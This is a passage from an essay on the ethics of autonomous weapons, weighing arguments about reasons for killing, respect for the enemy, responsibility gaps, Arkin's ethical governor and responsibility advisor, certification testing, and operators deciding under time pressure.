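In their second argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might pick the right targets, but say it still wouldn't act for the right reasons, because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. They compare it with a sociopathic soldier who keeps the laws of war but is unmoved by killing. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, however well they behaved. Purves and colleagues accept that saving enough lives could outweigh this objection, so they don't rule out these weapons entirely.

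In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later conceded that this argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act out of hatred or revenge either. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) goes further and prefers a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons to ordinary soldiers, who will probably but not certainly act for the right ones.

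This reply seriously weakens the case for human decision by making it depend on how often soldiers kill for bad reasons, the kind of fact Purves and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on. But the reply compares soldiers with machines that choose their own targets. When a pilot selects a truck and the drone only steers, the objection about reasons doesn't apply, because the pilot supplies the reason for destroying the truck.

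### Respect for the person who is killed

Many people feel that it is degrading to die because a machine chose you. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that there is a stronger case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings, but he objects to it on these grounds:

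1. Killing in war can be just only if the killer relates to the enemy as a person and recognises what makes him a legitimate target.
2. A machine can't do this, and when it chooses the target, its choice comes between the victim and whoever launched it.
3. Therefore, nobody has treated the victim as a person, which is deeply disrespectful.

Jenkins and Purves answered in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016) that these weapons do not really differ from accepted ones. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a barracks, for instance, knows nothing about the people asleep inside. Using a machine could even show more respect if it spared more civilians.

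Skerker and colleagues tried to repair Sparrow's argument. In their account, opposing soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by each other. People can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it. A machine that can't fear death or care about its future lacks this understanding. Soldiers therefore haven't given it permission to target them, and an officer who sends it wrongs them. Similarly, a client who shows her accountant her finances hasn't allowed him to pass them to another firm. An officer who fires a cruise missile doesn't wrong soldiers in this way, because he chooses the target himself and can understand what he is doing.

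A referee presented them with a dilemma. If a machine is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is just a tool, and the officer does the killing. If it can follow them, it seems to be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up rights to it after all. They accept the point about simple machines, but reply that a sophisticated one might break fewer rules just because it sees better and reacts faster, without understanding why the rules matter. That is a good answer, but it concedes a lot, because a mine that compares engine sounds is a tool in this sense, and so, probably, are most weapons that choose targets today.

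One of the three philosophers doesn't share the feeling behind the argument, and says he finds death by robot no more repellent than death by terrorist. Respect for soldiers could also harm other people. If the machine would kill fewer bystanders, a woman in the market has good reason to care more about surviving than about whether her killer could have understood her death.

### Nobody to blame

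Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew they were surrendering and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Skerker and colleagues summarise Sparrow's argument in steps that come to this:

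1. An army may wage war only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They can't justly blame the programmers or the commander for what an autonomous weapon decides.
3. They can't blame the weapon.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. Therefore, an army may not wage war with such weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 2 by pointing out that a machine that learns can make choices its programmers couldn't predict. The commander's orders influence those choices but don't determine them. He defends premise 3 by arguing that blame requires the possibility of punishment, and that nobody can make a machine suffer in a way the victims' relatives would recognise. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes choices the commander doesn't control but is too young to answer for them. Philosophers call the result a *responsibility gap*, a harmful outcome for which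 no person can fairly be held responsible.

Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), argues that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If the machine only carries out its program, people made the decisions earlier. Wood (2024) adds that in almost every case, some person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon.

Wood is right to hold the commander responsible for the deployment. A commander who knows that a weapon picks a wrong target in one attack out of 20 should expect about ten wrong targets in 200 attacks, and accepts that risk by using it. But nobody can tell a dead man's family why the weapon chose him, and Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know why as well as who is responsible. A stray artillery shell raises a similar problem, and Sparrow accepted in 2007 that the autonomous weapons of the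 time were still comparable to artillery.

Sparrow also thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem only for a while, because faster combat would push armies to drop the requirement. Even while approval is still required, a pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe relies on the computer's decisions when he fires. An officer who approves a target from a name, a score and a summary relies on the computer in much the same way.

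### Angry soldiers and calm machines

Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, compares machines with the average soldier instead of an ideal one. He bases his picture of that soldier mainly on a survey of American troops in the Iraq war, published in 2006 by the US Army Surgeon General's office. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the word "staggering" for the number of war crimes that troops admitted, the number they saw but didn't report, and their ignorance of what counts as a war crime.

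A machine feels no fear or anger, and it has no need to defend itself. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that it should put civilians' safety before its own survival. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because it could contain a bomb. A robot could hold its fire until the threat was certain, and the army would at worst lose a robot. This is probably the paper's best point, because it doesn't require the robot to have good judgement. But a remotely controlled robot offers the same advantage with a person still deciding, since the operator is far from the car.

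The survey also covers only soldiers, so it can't show that a machine would do better. It is good evidence that soldiers commit crimes, and it supports Heller (2023), who argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. Marta Bo, replying to Heller, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that anger isn't the only source of atrocities, since colonial wars and genocides involved highly systematic killing. A machine given a wrong target list would attack the targets on it without the reluctance that sometimes makes soldiers refuse.

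Philosophical Disquisitions gives an invented example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. In 100 attacks the soldier would make 15 more mistakes than the machine, and the quality of the soldier's reasoning would hardly justify them. But an army can also have a person review the machine's choices. If the reviewer caught even one of the machine's five errors, and had the time and information to avoid adding others, the two together would do better than either alone.

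### Certification

Cummings would have people approve targets early, and she would use tests to compare weapons with people. In Technology and Society, she extends this testing to moving targets. A weapon would have to prove significantly better than people at identifying the target, responding to events and respecting the rules of engagement. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

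One of her examples shows how low the human standard can be. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed.

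Cummings admits that engineers don't know how to test learning systems for errors in situations nobody foresaw. Her examples of poor computer vision, such as a program confused by an overturned school bus, date from 2019. Recognition has improved since, but an enemy still has a strong incentive to create situations the testers missed. An army would also have to repeat the tests when the software changed. Even a weapon that recognises lorries perfectly could hit one that is no longer worth attacking. Certification is therefore a good way to address doubts about identification, but it leaves the moral judgement to people who decide in advance.

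### A decision on a ridge

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes what it can be like to decide on the spot. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gunners confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility.

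Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he wants people to make the decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome in 2009, but he would want it only to inform the decision.

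His story can't show that people judge more accurately, because a trained officer with good support got it wrong. His sources may also have been less independent than they seemed, since men who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see movement as hostile, much as the same interference can mislead two Patriot batteries. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls the opposite case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who dismissed a computer warning of an American missile launch in 1983. Petrov has become the model of human judgement partly because the warning was false.

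The better evidence in Ramos's account is that afterwards he knew what he had heard and why he had believed it, and he could answer for the decision at once. An officer who had launched a target-seeking weapon the day before could have answered only for launching it.

### A name on the orders

Supporters of dividing the work between people and machines can try to establish responsibility in advance. If a commander approves the goals, constraints and endings of a mission, and the machine only carries them out, one named person can answer for the result. Arkin and colleagues designed a program, the *responsibility advisor*, to make people accept this explicitly before a mission:

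1. It checks the operator's identity, authority and date of training.
2. The operator selects a mission that a superior has already approved.
3. It displays each obligation to use lethal force in plain words, along with related cases, and the operator accepts them one by one.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility.

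The program then passes the rules to the ethical governor. One person alone can stop the robot, but it takes two people with separate codes to make it fire when the governor forbids it. The program reports this override to higher authorities.

An override meant to stop an attack could later allow one, because it reverses whatever the governor decides, in either direction. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot. If civilians then arrive and the governor withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the formula reverses that decision too and lets the robot fire. The two-code rule should prevent this, but only if programmers apply it to this case or cancel the override whenever the governor changes its decision.

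Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the program displayed the right rules. In one scenario, based on video of a helicopter attack in which the pilot received an order to kill a wounded man, it correctly displayed the relevant laws. They left it to later experiments to test whether seeing the rules would make users obey the law more closely. Users of Claude Code accept nearly all of its permission requests, so operators might well learn to click through reminders of their obligations too.

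Naming one person also leaves out others who were involved. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code. US Army War College Press (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Sharing responsibility is fairer, but it lets each person blame the others. Some philosophers suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Someone would then always be answerable, but that person could accept responsibility without controlling or understanding the machine's actions.

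### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that a signature alone can't meet. They started from *guidance control*, a philosophical account of when someone is responsible for an action. As Devitt explains it, the person must be able to reason about the action, change course for ethical reasons and reach the decision through their own thinking.

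*Tracking* requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to them. If the commander would call off an attack because a bus had arrived, the system should stop the attack when one arrives. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

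If a drone loses its radio link after a pilot locks on to a truck, it can still satisfy tracing, because the pilot knows what it will do. But it fails tracking if the bus arrives and the drone flies on. A targeting program that avoids civilians very well but that nobody in the chain of command understands might satisfy tracking and fail tracing. Devitt's example of an archer shows why understanding matters. An expert senses the wind and waits for a lull, while a novice who wants just as much to hit the target shoots too soon and has much less control.

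Mission orders help more with tracing than with tracking. A commander who has rehearsed every path knows what the submarine will do and can answer for it. But the submarine responds only to the reasons someone wrote down and the facts its sensors detect, so it still passes the life raft. Devitt asks whether it would be moral for a missile to abort by itself if a child walked into the target building. It probably would be, and it would improve tracking, as long as the commander knew when the missile might abort. So more autonomy can sometimes make a weapon follow human reasons more closely.

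### Crumple zones and buffers

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they could hardly control. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, warns that blame tends to fall this way unless organisations assign responsibilities explicitly. Operators can remain formally responsible while losing any practical way to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

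The responsibility advisor could create this situation. Suppose an operator accepts an obligation to attack enemy convoys, and the software mislabels a line of ambulances as a convoy. Investigators would find her name under the order, though she could neither see the error nor correct it. Fairer investigators would ask, for each thing someone signed for, whether that person could have known about the problem and changed the outcome. They would also look at the manufacturer. Cummings notes that the United States protects weapon makers from liability for accidents on the battlefield, and she wants to end this. That protection lets the company that knows most about the software avoid much of the cost of its mistakes.

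Cummings has also described a *moral buffer*, an interface that distances people from what they are doing and lets them feel that the computer is responsible. Approving a strike is easier when the screen reads "Target 47: approve" than when it shows a man with his children. The same console could let an operator feel little while approving a strike and then leave them with all the blame for it.

Distance doesn't always have this effect. The health professionals in the triage study still felt almost fully responsible when they followed a program's advice. *Conscientious Centaurs* argues that working closely with machines may expose soldiers to new kinds of moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. A designer could weaken the buffer by showing the operator who is likely to be hurt, but if she has no time to act on that information, it may only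 add to her distress.

### With seconds to decide

With four speedboats approaching, the harbour operator has only a few seconds for each. She can confirm a boat's label in that time, but she can hardly weigh the danger of a bomb against the chance that the boat is harmless. The reasons for firing then come from whoever set the rules, so the argument that people act for moral reasons can't justify asking her to confirm it.

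Skerker and colleagues could reply that what matters is her capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not she uses it. This argument holds despite the deadline, but it would also hold if she had only half a second to decide, so it offers little reassurance to the people in the boats. The argument from respect has the same weakness if it requires no more than a hurried key press.

Sparrow's argument doesn't justify relying on the operator's approval, because she has no more control over the result than the commander in his example. Blaming her would only make her the crumple zone. The argument does support holding people responsible if they had time to decide, such as the commander who chose the firing mode and the officials who accepted the software. They can meet the tracing condition even when she can't.

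Arkin's and Cummings's arguments are stronger when there is less time to decide, because a hurried person catches fewer of the machine's errors. Both arguments still depend on test results for the particular task, since a machine that identifies incoming missiles better than any sailor may be very bad at working out why a speedboat is approaching.

Even a few seconds can be enough for an operator to stop an attack. She can recognise a child on deck almost at once and hold fire without calculating what the attack would be worth. She needs a clear picture and a control that only stops the attack. Waiting also has to be less dangerous than firing, which may be true in the harbour but rarely is for a ship with a missile seven seconds away.
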